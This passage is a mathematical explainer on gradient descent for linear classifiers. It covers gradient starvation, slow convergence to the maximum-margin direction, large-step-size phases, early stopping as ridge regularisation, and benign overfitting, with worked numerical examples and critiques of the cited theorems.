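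1/(1 + e^(−f·log((1−δ)/δ))).

Expressed as odds, this limit is the odds for the common feature raised to the power f. With f = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, odds of 9,999 to 1 become about 2.5 to 1, a confidence of 72%. With f = 0.01, the limit is 52%, barely above chance.

The proof uses the fact that the residual weight is never larger on examples with both features than on examples with x₁ alone. β therefore never grows faster than fα, and if it also starts below fα, it stays there. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the resulting bound "partly unfair" because this starting condition favours the common feature. They relax the condition in an appendix, which adds a term to the bound that depends on the initial weights and is small when those weights are small.

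A more serious limitation is that the bound would hold with equality even without starvation. If the residual weights were constant, β would equal f times α, because x₂ occurs in only a fraction f of the examples. The bound therefore measures how rare x₂ is, and the effect of starvation is the amount by which the true confidence falls below the bound.

We can separate the two effects with a linear readout. We fix v at 1, start α and β at zero, and give x₁ and x₂ length one. We then solve the equations until the examples with only x₁ reach 99.99% confidence. For comparison, we put x₂ in separate examples that do not contain x₁ but still make up a fraction f of the class.

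| Fraction f with the rare feature | Bound on confidence for x₂ alone | Actual confidence, features together | Confidence if x₂ has its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 89% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 75% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 66% | 99.9% |

The last column shows the result for an equally rare feature that doesn't share residual weights with the common one. A feature found in 10% of the class would reach 99.9% confidence by the time the common feature reached 99.99%. When the common feature also appears in those examples, the rare feature reaches only 66%. Rarity alone has a small effect after such long training, because examples that contain only x₂ keep increasing the weight on x₂ until they too have large margins.

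Unlike in the (3, 1) case, w also turns in this example. With f = 0.5, its angle from the x₁ axis starts at 27 degrees and falls to 13 degrees by the end of the run. Examples containing both features gain margin faster and lose their influence sooner. The examples that remain influential contain only x₁, so they turn w towards the common feature. Starvation can thus make an initial preference more extreme, unless both features occur in every example.

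Tachet des Combes and colleagues also compare cross-entropy with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), whose slope is −1 below a margin of 1 and zero above it. When all inputs within a class are identical, their network's output grows exponentially under hinge loss until it reaches 1, then stops. Under cross-entropy it eventually grows only logarithmically. They present this as a result about training speed and don't address competition between features. The hinge loss doesn't prevent that competition either. Applied to a linear readout in the (3, 1) case, it gives the weak coordinate a final weight of 0.1 when it trains with the strong one and 1 when it trains alone.

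### The experiment with cats and dogs

To test starvation on images, Tachet des Combes and colleagues made brightness a perfect predictor of the label in a dataset of 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog pictures. They rescaled the pixel values of the cat pictures to between 0 and 127 and those of the dog pictures to between 128 and 255. They then trained a deep convolutional network similar to VGG16, a standard image classifier, on the altered pictures without regularisation.

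The network correctly classified 100% of the altered training and test pictures. On the unaltered test pictures, its accuracy was 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The training pictures still contained shapes, whiskers and everything else that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

This is good evidence that the network relied on brightness, but weaker evidence for the mechanism. The experiment did not measure residual weights or track how the shape features grew, and a network that had learned shapes fairly well could still fail if brightness outweighed them in the final score. Brightness was also the most frequent cue and changed every pixel, so its advantage could have come from its frequency or its scale.

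### A definition based on the end of training

Pezeshki and colleagues give a formal definition that covers both networks and linear readouts. They replace each input with its tangent features, the derivatives of the network's output on that input with respect to every parameter, taken at the start of training. In a very wide network these derivatives barely change during training, so the output is approximately a linear function of the parameters. A linear readout's tangent features are its inputs, and its output is exactly linear in the parameters.

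Each row of the matrix Z is one example's tangent features multiplied by its label. The singular value decomposition of Z is USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S is diagonal. Feature j is defined as column j of V, which is a direction in the space of tangent features. Its strength s_j is the jth diagonal entry of S, and column j of U shows how strongly each example contains the feature and whether the feature supports the example's label. The response to the feature, R_j, is s_j times the component of the weights along it.

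Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the final response to j:

dR_j/d(s_i²) < 0 at the minimum of the loss.

In the two-point example above, the second feature has strength 2, so its response is twice its weight. The feature is starved in this sense under logistic loss, where the values in the column fall, but not under squared loss, where they stay constant.

To analyse the minimum, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite training as a problem about the examples. They use logistic loss with weight decay of strength κ, which adds κ/2 times the squared length of the weights. At the minimum, the weights equal 1/κ times the sum of the label-signed examples, each multiplied by its residual weight. The residual weights q therefore determine everything, and one can look for them directly by following

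dq/dt = η·[log((1 − q)/q) − (1/κ)ZZᵀq],

where η is a learning rate and the logarithm applies to each entry. The logarithm is the margin that an example must have for its residual weight to be q. The other term is the margin it gets from the weights that q implies. The process comes to rest when the two agree.

The matrix ZZᵀ = US²Uᵀ contains the inner products between label-signed examples, and its off-diagonal entries couple their residual weights. These entries vanish if all features have the same strength (with as many features as examples), or if each feature belongs to a single example. (Penalising the outputs instead of the weights, a method they call spectral decoupling, removes this coupling for any data.)

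Their main theorem takes two features with s₁ > s₂ and

U = [[√(1 − δ²), −δ], [δ, √(1 − δ²)]],

where the inner brackets are rows and δ is small and positive. Each feature then belongs mostly to one example, or one block of similar examples, with a slight overlap. The theorem states that dR₂/d(s₁²) is negative, so the stronger feature starves the weaker one.

### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

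The proof uses an approximate minimum. It replaces log(1 − q) by −q, which is accurate when residual weights are small, and then linearises around the solution for δ = 0. One can check the result without either shortcut. Let a₁ and a₂ be the exact residual weights at δ = 0, and let p_i = κ/(a_i(1 − a_i)). Expanding the exact equation to first order in δ gives

dR₂/d(s₁²) = −δ·(s₂²/κ)·a₁(p₁ − p₂)/((s₁² + p₁)(s₂² + p₂)).

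The example with the stronger feature has the smaller residual weight, so a₁ < a₂ < 1/2 and p₁ > p₂. The derivative is negative, as the theorem states, and the approximations don't change its sign.

The sign of δ matters more. If δ is positive, the strong feature supports the correct label on both examples, while the weak feature supports the wrong label on the first. If δ is negative, the strong feature supports the wrong label on the second example, and the derivative becomes positive to first order. Strengthening the strong feature then increases the second example's residual weight, which increases the response to the weak feature.

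In the two-point data, reversing δ gives inputs (0.8s, 1.2) and (−0.6s, 1.6). The response to the weak feature then stays at about 1.46 for s = 2, 4 and 6, rising only in the third decimal place. So the theorem that a dominant feature starves another covers only cases where the dominant feature is right on every training example.

The definition needs weight decay because the responses would be infinite without it, but the decay can be weak. In the original two-point example, reducing κ from 1 to 0.0001 raises the weak feature's response from 0.21 to 1.69 at s = 2, and from 0.16 to 1.24 at s = 6. At both values of κ, the response is about a quarter smaller at s = 6 than at s = 2. As κ goes to zero, however, the ratio of the two margins approaches 1, and the weak response becomes the same fraction of the margins for every s in this range. The relative loss therefore fades, but only logarithmically.

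The definition also does not measure how fast a feature is learned. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the equation for q reaches the same end point as ordinary gradient descent but takes a different path. Their theorem therefore gives no learning times, and a feature could develop slowly for most of training without being starved by their definition.

The analysis assumes fixed tangent features, which is its largest limitation for ordinary networks, whose features change during training. Pezeshki and colleagues address this limitation with experiments on such networks. For one specific non-linear case, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that the large margins from a simple spurious feature exponentially suppress learning of the true signal in a two-layer network.

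The main difficulty in applying the definition to linear readouts is deciding what counts as a feature. In the (3, 1) case all the rows of Z are identical, so Z has only one singular direction with non-zero strength, (3, 1)/√10. The definition therefore treats the strong and weak coordinates as a single feature, which has no second feature to starve. Changing the first coordinate from 3 to 6 would reduce the weak weight at t = 10 from 0.46 to 0.16, but it would also turn the singular direction, so the derivative in the definition doesn't describe this change. The comparison with training alone does detect the reduced weak weight, for either loss function, because it lets us choose in advance which coordinates to treat as separate features.

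## Where does the direction end up after long training?

On separable data the residual weights shrink but never reach zero, so w keeps growing as long as training continues. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w tends to the maximum-margin direction.

Their theorem requires separable data and a smooth, strictly decreasing loss whose slope shrinks like e^(−m) at large margins m, as the slope of the logistic loss does. The step size must be fixed and not too large. For the average logistic loss, the limit is 8/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix M. The starting weights can be anything. After t steps,

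w(t) = ŵ log t + h(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin direction scaled so that its smallest margin is 1, which gives it length 1/γ for a dataset margin γ, and h(t) is a remainder. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, and in the exceptional ones it grows at most like log log t.

The loss then falls like 1/t, while the length of w grows like (log t)/γ. For almost all datasets, the distance between the unit vectors along w and along the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so one minus the cosine of the angle between them shrinks like 1/log² t.

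### Why the hardest examples take over

Suppose w has settled into a direction u and has length r. At large margins, an example's residual weight is about e^(−r·(u·z)). If u·z is 0.5 for one example and 0.7 for another, the first has e^(0.2r) times the residual weight of the second. That factor is about 7 when r is 10 and nearly 500 million when r is 100. As r grows, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margin, called the support vectors.

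w is the sum of its starting value and all the updates so far. Because its length grows without limit, the starting value and the early updates become negligible, so the limiting direction is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.

A short argument shows that only the maximum-margin direction fits this description. Scale the combination so that its smallest margin is 1, and call it ŵ = Σαᵢzᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0. For any other vector v whose margins are all at least 1,

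v·ŵ = Σαᵢ(v·zᵢ) ≥ Σαᵢ = ŵ·ŵ.

The last equality holds because ŵ·zᵢ = 1 for every support vector. So v cannot be shorter than ŵ, and ŵ is the solution of the maximum-margin problem.

The factor log t comes from matching the two sides of the update. In one step, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, and a support vector with margin log t has a residual weight of about 1/t. This sketch assumes that the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues prove this for almost all datasets by showing that the changes in h(t) shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

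### From the average example to the hardest one

The average example sets the first step from zero but loses its influence over long training, as a small case with an exact solution shows. Suppose 90% of the label-signed inputs are (1, 0) and the other 10% are (0, 1). The mean difference is (0.9, 0.1), which is 6.3 degrees from the first axis. The maximum-margin direction is at 45 degrees regardless of these proportions, because it depends only on which points occur.

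The two weights evolve separately here, and the same integration as in the (3, 1) case gives

w₁ + e^(w₁) − 1 = 0.9t and w₂ + e^(w₂) − 1 = 0.1t.

| Time t | Angle of w | Angle still to go | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 6.3° | 38.7° | 0.69 |
| 10 | 12.1° | 32.9° | 0.16 |
| 100 | 26.0° | 19.0° | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 33.9° | 11.1° | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 37.2° | 7.8° | 0.00020 |
| 1 million | 40.0° | 5.0° | 0.000002 |
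| 1 billion | 41.8° | 3.2° | 0.000000002 |

Late in training, the residual weights are about 1/(0.9t) for the common examples and 1/(0.1t) for the rare ones. The rare examples have nine times the weight but are nine times rarer, so the weight multiplied by the share of the data is about 1/t for both groups.

The original imbalance remains in the weights, though. The difference w₁ − w₂ rises to log 9, or 2.20, and stays there. The direction approaches 45 degrees only because this fixed difference becomes small relative to the length of w. That length grows logarithmically, so convergence is very slow.

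With a step size of 1, t is the number of steps. Getting within 5 degrees of the limit takes about a million steps, and getting within 2.5 degrees takes about 3 × 10¹¹, because halving a small angle means roughly squaring the training time. Getting within 1 degree takes about 7 × 10²⁷ steps, or more than 200 million years at a trillion steps per second. The theorem allows step sizes up to 8.9 here, which would cut these counts by at most a factor of nine. The readout classifies every training example correctly from the first step on, so training accuracy can't be used to tell that the direction is still changing.

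### Ties and offsets

The four-point sample with positive examples at (0, 0.5), (0, 1.5), (6, 0.5) and (6, 1.5) is one of the exceptional datasets. Its maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). The points (0, 0.5) and (6, 0.5) both have the smallest margin in that direction, but ŵ is a multiple of (0, 0.5) alone, so the coefficient of (6, 0.5) is zero.

The first weight keeps growing because no example pushes it down. For large t, it is about (1/6)·log(144 log t), while the second weight is about 2 log(t/16). A weight can therefore grow without bound and still have a zero coordinate in the limiting direction, if another weight grows fast enough. At t = 1 million, w is about 3 degrees from its limiting direction.

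Adding an offset to the readout also changes the limit slightly. The usual method is to append a constant 1 to every input, and the theorem then applies to the extended inputs. But as Soudry and colleagues point out, gradient descent then minimises the squared length of w plus the square of the offset, whereas the standard maximum-margin classifier minimises only the squared length of w, so the two can have different boundaries.

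### Losses with other tails

The rare examples catch up in the 90:10 case because the loss has an exponential tail, so making an example nine times as common adds only a constant, log 9, to its eventual margin. Suppose instead that the slope of the loss is −1/m² at large margins m. Then dw₁/dt = 0.9/w₁² and dw₂/dt = 0.1/w₂², so w₁³ approaches 2.7t and w₂³ approaches 0.3t. The ratio w₂/w₁ settles at the cube root of 1/9, or 0.48, so the direction converges to 25.7 degrees, a limit that depends on how common each kind of example is.

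*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that the limit is still the maximum-margin direction if the slope of the loss shrinks faster than every power of 1/m and some technical conditions hold. The proof assumes that the weights and the gradient each converge in direction. If the slope shrinks only as a power of 1/m, gradient descent need not reach the maximum margin. With the hinge loss, it typically stops at a finite point that depends on where it started.

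Nacson and colleagues show that, within a broad family of losses and with a fixed step size, an exponential tail like that of the logistic loss gives the best convergence rate for the margin, 1/log t. For a lighter tail such as e^(−m²), their bound is only 1/√(log t).

Increasing the step size during training helps much more. For the exponential loss, they prove a rate of (log t)/√t when the step size grows to compensate for the shrinking gradient. In the limit of small steps, dividing the gradient by the current loss changes how fast w moves but not its path. In the 90:10 case, w would then come within 1 degree of its limiting direction after about 127 units of the rescaled time, instead of 7 × 10²⁷ units of the original time.

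### Data that no readout separates

If the classes overlap thoroughly, a finite w minimizes the logistic loss, and w stops growing. Other datasets fall between this case and full separability because a readout can separate only part of the data. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) describe the limit for all of these cases in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*.

An example belongs to the separable part of the data if some vector gives it a positive margin without giving any example a negative one. The remaining examples conflict with one another, and their loss has a unique finite minimiser, v, in the space they span. Gradient descent approaches the ray v + r·u, where r grows without limit. Of all directions perpendicular to the conflicting examples, u gives the separable part the largest margin.

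If we flip the labels of a few common examples in the 90:10 case, so that 89% of the label-signed inputs are (1, 0), 1% are (−1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1), the first weight levels off at log 89, or about 4.49, where the gradients from the correct and flipped labels cancel. The second feature has no flipped labels, so its weight keeps growing. The direction passes 45 degrees around t = 920, is at 69 degrees by t = 1 million, and tends to 90 degrees. The limiting direction therefore has no component along the first feature, even though that feature is right in about 99% of the examples containing it.

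The flipped examples have this effect because they are exact opposites of other examples. When there are more coordinates than examples, the data usually remain separable even if one label is wrong. The mislabelled example is then likely to be among the hardest to classify, so it can help determine the maximum-margin direction.

### How much alignment comes early

The 1/log t rate describes the last part of the approach, not how close w gets in the first few hundred steps. Bao studies this early stage by tracking the alignment error V, which is one minus the cosine between w and the maximum-margin direction u*. All inputs have length at most one, and the main analysis uses the exponential loss e^(−m).

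With w split into its length r and direction u as before, the equation of motion for u gives

dV/dt = −(L/r)·K.

Here L is the loss, and K is the inner product of the average label-signed input, weighted by the examples' current pulls, with the part of u* perpendicular to u. The loss falls no faster than about 1/t, and r grows no faster than about (log t)/γ². If K stays above a positive constant k, V decreases at a rate of at least roughly kγ²/(t log t). The integral of 1/(t log t) is log log t, so the guaranteed reduction in the alignment error grows like log log t.

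Bao states the time needed to reach an error δ as O(exp(exp(−δ))). Taken literally, this bound would be a constant, because the expression lies between 1 and 2.72 for every positive δ. In the proof, the sufficient time is instead doubly exponential in (V(0) − δ)/(kγ²), which is the required reduction in error divided by a constant that depends on the data.

That constant can be very small. If the dataset margin is 0.5 and the average example has a margin of 0.8 in the direction u*, Bao's formula gives k = 0.040 at an error of 0.5. To guarantee that the error falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the bound in the proof requires a training time so long that the number has more than 100 million digits. Bao presents early alignment as much faster than the asymptotic rate, but a bound this large cannot explain why alignment happens quickly in practice.

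A lower bound of the same form shows that the error can fall by at most a constant plus a multiple of log log t. Bao therefore calls the analysis tight, but the multiples differ greatly. In the same example, the coefficient of log log t is about 6.2 in the lower bound and 0.005 in the upper bound.

The upper bound also stops applying well before full alignment. As u approaches u*, the part of u* perpendicular to u shrinks to zero, so K cannot stay above a fixed positive constant. Bao can guarantee a positive K only until the cosine between u and u* reaches about γ, or about √γ if the average example has a margin close to 1 in the direction u*. With γ = 0.1, these are angles of 84 and 72 degrees.

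Training from zero satisfies the general guarantee immediately. The first step is along the average label-signed input z̄, and

cosine = z̄·u*/|z̄| ≥ γ,

because every example has z·u* ≥ γ and |z̄| is at most 1. The same argument covers every later step, since w remains a sum of examples with non-negative coefficients. In the favourable case z̄·u* is close to 1, so the first step is already almost aligned with u* and does better than √γ.

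The theorem also shows that even if w initially points away from u*, it comes within 90 degrees of u* after a finite time and then reaches the guaranteed cosine. Bao treats this time as a constant, although the bound on it grows exponentially with the starting length of w divided by γ. The result extends to small discrete steps and to the logistic loss, though for the logistic loss the guarantee involves another constant that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

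Bao's simulations mostly measure how quickly w outgrows its small random starting value, not how quickly it turns from the average example to the hardest ones. With 50 points in the plane and dataset margins from 0.1 to 0.5, the cosine between w and u* reached γ after 17 to 36 steps and 0.999 after 115 to 195. The step size was about 0.001, so 195 steps amount to only 0.19 units of time. No example's margin under w could exceed roughly 0.2 by then, so all examples still had similar influence. The weight vector was therefore still following the average example, which must have pointed almost exactly along u* in these datasets.

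### Steps too large for a steady descent

When the step size exceeds the limit in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, the loss can rise from one step to the next. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) proves that the direction still converges to the maximum-margin direction at a rate of 1/log t, for any constant step size. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the data and all have positive coefficients in ŵ.

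The proof splits w into a component along u* and a component perpendicular to it. Every example increases the component along u*. No perpendicular direction separates the support vectors, so if w moves far in one of these directions, some support vector gets a low margin and its gradient pulls w back. The logistic loss limits the strength of this pull because a residual weight never exceeds 1, so the perpendicular component stays bounded.

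The exponential loss has no such limit. Wu and colleagues give an example with two label-signed inputs, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), where γ is below 1/4 and the step size is at least 4. From certain starting points, the second weight changes sign at every step, the loss goes to infinity, and the direction never settles.

Large steps can also lower the logistic loss faster. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) divides training into an unstable phase, in which the loss may go up and down, and a stable phase, in which it only falls. Larger steps give a lower loss in the stable phase, so the disadvantage of a large step size depends on how long the unstable phase lasts. The paper bounds that length by a multiple of the step size.

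*Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) improves the bound on the length of the unstable phase for two-dimensional data. Once the step size is large enough, the new bound no longer depends on it and is of order n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ² for n examples. The loss is low enough for stability in a region around the maximum-margin direction, and this region widens with distance from the origin. To keep missing the region, w has to jump across it. Each jump multiplies the component of w along u* by at least 1 + γ², so the jumps cannot continue for long.

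Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the length of the unstable phase would not depend on the step size in higher dimensions either. Wen, Wen and Teng disproved this in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026). For a fixed number of examples n and a fixed, sufficiently small margin, the worst-case length in d dimensions grows like the logarithm of the step size, raised to the power min(n, d) − 2. In their hard cases, an example with almost no residual weight gradually loses margin as other examples drive the updates to w, until it significantly affects the updates again. This can happen repeatedly, and the loss can keep oscillating even after w classifies every example correctly.

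These results on the unstable phase are about the loss, and a low loss does not mean the direction is close to its limit. In the 90:10 case, a step size of 1,000 takes w from zero to (450, 50) in one step. The loss is then about 2 × 10⁻²³, which would take about 10²³ steps to reach with a step size of 1. But w still points along the mean difference, at 6.3 degrees. The residual weights are so small that w stays within a fraction of a degree of that direction for about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. After that many steps with a step size of 1, w would be within 1.5 degrees of the maximum-margin direction. The theorem of Wu and colleagues still holds, but its constants can grow exponentially with the step size.

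### Long weights left by an earlier task

Large starting weights can delay convergence to the limiting direction in the same way. After long training on one separable task, the weight vector has length roughly (log t)/γ, which may be large when training on the next task begins. Xiao and Jia approximate the path from such a start as a series of straight segments, and the early segments correct the misclassified examples.

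Once every margin is non-negative, the example with the smallest margin has by far the largest residual weight, so w moves only in that example's direction. When another example's margin becomes equally small, w moves along the shortest weighted average of the tied examples. In the worked case, z₁ = (2, 0), z₂ = (1, 2), and w starts at R·(−1, −0.2), where R sets the initial scale. The correction ends at R·(0, 0.2). From there w moves along z₁ until the two margins are equal, at R·(0.4, 0.2). It then moves along (3/5)z₁ + (2/5)z₂ = (1.6, 0.8), which keeps the margins equal and is the maximum-margin direction.

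On this path, correcting the errors takes about 0.8R units of time. The move along z₁ takes about e^(0.8R)/2 units, because its margin must rise from 0 to 0.8R while the residual weight shrinks exponentially. For R = 20 the two times are 16 and about 4 million units, and for R = 50 they are 40 and about 10¹⁷. A model may therefore fix its training errors quickly and then remain far from the maximum-margin direction for the rest of any realistic run.

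Performance on other inputs can get worse during training. Xiao and Jia add a third coordinate that is zero in every training example, so its weight keeps its starting value, R. They track the loss on a test example with label-signed input (−0.4, 1, −0.08). The test margin starts at 0.12R, falls to −0.04R when the two training margins become equal, and later turns positive again. For R = 50, the test loss rises from about 0.002 to 2.1 before falling back towards zero.

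## Does stopping early give a better direction than training to the end?

With unlimited data, stopping early does not give a better direction. In the two-Gaussian example, the direction keeps improving as long as training continues. On a finite sample, long training can also fit noise.

If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as examples, some weight vector w gives every training example a margin of exactly 1, whatever the labels are and however much the classes overlap. Gradient descent then converges toward a maximum-margin direction that fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

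In a small example, 10 of 100 training examples have flipped labels. Each input, multiplied by its label, has a signal coordinate of +1 if the label is correct and −1 if it is flipped, plus a noise vector of length 5. The noise vectors are perpendicular to the signal and to one another, as random vectors nearly are in high dimensions. The angle between w and the signal direction is 32 degrees after the first step and 63 degrees in the limit of long training. Over the same period, the flipped examples' share of the squared length of w's noise part grows from 10% to 70%. If the noise in new examples has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each of 400 directions, which gives it a typical length of 5, the error on correctly labelled new examples rises from practically zero to 2%.

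Without the flipped labels, w would stay at 27 degrees throughout, because all the residual weights would remain equal.

### Confidence and direction

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs drawn from a single Gaussian with covariance Σ. The label of x is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is a true weight vector. This model is "well specified", meaning that a linear readout can represent the true probabilities, and w* minimises both the expected logistic loss and the expected error. By Stein's lemma, the average of each input multiplied by its label is a multiple of Σw*, so the first gradient step again overweights the high-variance directions relative to w*.

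The stopping rule ends training when the training loss falls to the level that w* achieves on the same sample. If w* has infinite length, which is possible in infinitely many dimensions, the rule uses a truncated version of it. The excess logistic risk is the trained classifier's expected loss on new data minus that of w*. Under this rule, the excess risk tends to zero as the sample grows, for every problem of this kind in which the total variance and w*ᵀΣw* are finite.

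The expected loss is infinite at convergence. Any boundary misclassifies some share of new examples, and the loss on each is roughly the size of its negative margin, which grows in proportion to the length of w. The predicted probabilities also go to 0 or 1, so they never approach the true ones. This result concerns the length of w rather than its direction, since rescaling the final w to a moderate length would make the expected loss finite again.

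Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the classification error of every readout that separates the training data. They assume that w* involves only a few eigenvectors of the covariance Σ and that Σ has rank of order n log n for n examples. With high probability, the error then exceeds the best possible error by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10¹².

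The early-stopped readout's excess error is at most √2 times the square root of its excess logistic risk. If the covariance eigenvalues fall like 1/i² and w* has finite length, this bound shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3), so eight times as many examples halve it. The comparison with training to the end uses sequences of problems whose dimension grows with n. In a fixed number of dimensions, data from overlapping classes would eventually stop being separable as n grew, and the lower bound would no longer apply.

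The simulation uses 1,000 examples with 2,000 coordinates each. Coordinate i has variance 1/i², and w* has 100 non-zero entries. The excess loss and excess error are both small at a well-chosen stopping time and grow once w separates the training data.

### Stopping early as a form of ridge

Ridge regularisation here means weight decay of strength κ on the average loss. Wu and colleagues compare the readout after training time t with the ridge solution at κ = 1/t. For any smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the two vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

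The 45-degree guarantee is loose because the mean-difference and Fisher directions in the two-Gaussian example are only 67 degrees apart. While margins are small, the linearised equation gives a much tighter bound. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, gradient flow has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−x) of the distance to its final value, where x = λt/4, and the ridge solution has covered x/(1 + x). The first fraction is between 1 and 1.30 times the second for every x, so the gradient flow and ridge vectors are within 7.5 degrees of each other.

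For balanced classes with opposite means, the ridge solution in this approximation points along

(Σ + (4/t)·I)⁻¹μ.

Stopping at time t is roughly like adding 4/t to every within-class variance before computing the Fisher direction. As t grows, this addition shrinks and the result moves from the mean-difference direction to Fisher's. In the two-Gaussian example at t = 1, the formula gives an angle of 46 degrees and the linearised path gives 43.

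Late in training on separable data, both paths approach the maximum-margin direction. Wu and colleagues show that the distance between suitably matched points on the two paths goes to zero if the support vectors span the data. But they also give a two-point dataset on which this distance grows without limit, though slowly, like log log |w|.

### Gaussian classes with flipped labels

Buna and colleagues take the two-class Gaussian model with labels flipped at a rate p below one half, and stop training at the first step where

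|w| ≥ 4·|Σ⁻¹μ|.

The factor of 4 comes from an inequality for gradient descent from zero. For any comparison vector u, step size s and number of steps t,

|w − u|²/(2st) + L(w) ≤ L(u) + |u|²/(2st),

where L is the training loss. Let u be the minimiser of the population loss, which is at most 2|Σ⁻¹μ| long. If the training loss of w is still above that of u, the inequality forces |w − u| < |u|, and hence |w| < 4|Σ⁻¹μ|. Once w reaches the threshold, its training loss must therefore be at least as low as that of u, while its length is still under control.

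This rule does not stop training especially early. With unlimited data, w would never reach the threshold, so it would finish turning towards the Fisher direction. The rule cuts off the later growth that is possible only because the sample is separable.

If the i-th eigenvalue of Σ falls like i^(−2a) with a > 1/2, the excess error of the stopped readout is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the excess error is of order (log n)/n. Buna and colleagues also prove that no method, linear or not, can improve on these rates for the worst μ with |Σ⁻¹μ| ≤ √(2/λ₁), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

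The first rate follows from a rough calculation. Let v be the component of Σ⁻¹μ along an eigenvector with variance λ. The squared gap between the means, in units of the spread, is λv² up to a constant, and it is detectable from n examples if it exceeds about 1/n. In the worst case, a Fisher vector of fixed length spreads evenly over k directions, so each v² is about 1/k. The last of these directions has variance of about k^(−2a), so it is detectable as long as k^(−2a)/k > 1/n, which gives k = n^(1/(2a+1)). The information lost beyond that point is about k^(−2a), or n^(−2a/(2a+1)). With a = 1 and 1,000 examples, only about ten directions are worth learning, however many coordinates there are.

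Readouts that separate the training data do worse. Buna and colleagues prove that these readouts have an excess error of at least order n/d when d is sufficiently large compared with n. When d is about n log n, this lower bound is of order 1/log n. Going from a thousand examples to a million only halves 1/log n, while it reduces n^(−2/3) by a factor of 100.

In whitened coordinates, the proof splits w into a part in a few signal directions and a part in all the others. Because the classes overlap, any signal part gets a constant fraction of the training examples wrong by a fixed amount. The other part must correct all these errors, but per unit of length it can raise the smallest margin among those examples by only about √(d/n). It must therefore be at least of order √(n/d) times as long as the signal part, which sets a minimum angle between the Fisher direction and any separating readout.

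Two further experiments ran gradient descent on 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions with 10% of labels flipped. The eigenvalues fell like 1/i² in one and exponentially in the other. In both cases, the median excess error over repeated runs fell and then rose as w approached separation. When the sample size was varied, the errors at the theoretical stopping time closely followed the predicted rates.

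Three assumptions favour stopping early here. The first is the decaying spectrum, which leaves little total variance in the many weak directions.

The second is the bound on Σ⁻¹μ, which limits the difference between the means along each eigenvector to a multiple of the variance there, so a low-variance direction cannot carry much of the information. The two-Gaussian example breaks this condition, because its Fisher vector has length 4.01 and the limit is 0.47. The upper bound on the error still applies to longer Fisher vectors, but with constants that grow exponentially. For that example, the factor that converts excess loss into excess error is above 10⁹⁵.

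The third is that the stopping time depends on |Σ⁻¹μ|, which nobody knows before training. The rule of Wu and colleagues also depends on an unknown, w*. Buna and colleagues call their theorem an existence result rather than a ready-to-use algorithm. In practice one would stop when held-out error starts to rise, but their theorem does not cover that rule.

### When fitting everything does little harm

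The lower bound of order n/d is very weak when d is far larger than n, and the maximum-margin direction can predict well in that case. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

Suppose we keep the 100 examples with ten flipped labels, but make each noise vector 50 long and spread it over a million directions, so that a new example has noise of only 0.05 in each. The angle between w and the signal is then 80.9 degrees after the first step and 81.0 degrees in the limit. Although w is nearly perpendicular to the signal, its error on correctly labelled new examples is only 0.07% after the first step and 0.08% in the limit. Almost all of w is memorised noise, but this causes few errors because the noise in a new example is nearly perpendicular to it.

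Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, prove a general version for two classes with opposite means, a shared covariance, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and no flipped labels. They need the total variance (the sum of the eigenvalues λ_k) to be at least a constant times the largest of n^(3/2)·λ₁, n·√(Σλ_k²) and n·√(log n)·√(μᵀΣμ). They also need |μ|² to be at least a constant times √(μᵀΣμ). With high probability, the error of the maximum-margin readout is then at most

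exp(−C·n|μ|⁴ / (n·μᵀΣμ + Σλ_k² + n·λ₁²)),

where C is a constant. For Gaussian classes, they prove lower bounds of the same form when either of the first two terms in the denominator dominates.

The condition on the total variance makes every training example a support vector. The maximum-margin readout is then the shortest w that gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and this w has an explicit formula.

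The sum of the eigenvalues has to be large, but the error bound involves the sum of their squares, so a long tail of small eigenvalues is best. Cao and colleagues analyze the case λ_k = k^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, a fixed large sample and a growing dimension d. If α is below 1/2, the length of μ has to grow faster than d^(1/4−α/2) for the error to vanish. If α is above 1/2, the length still has to grow, but its rate need not depend on d. The bound also improves when μ lies along a low-variance direction.

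The two sets of theorems therefore cover different data. In this family, benign overfitting occurs when the eigenvalues fall more slowly than 1/k, so the total variance grows without limit as dimensions are added. The optimal polynomial rates for early stopping apply when the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/k, so the total variance stays bounded. Neither result shows whether early stopping helps in general.

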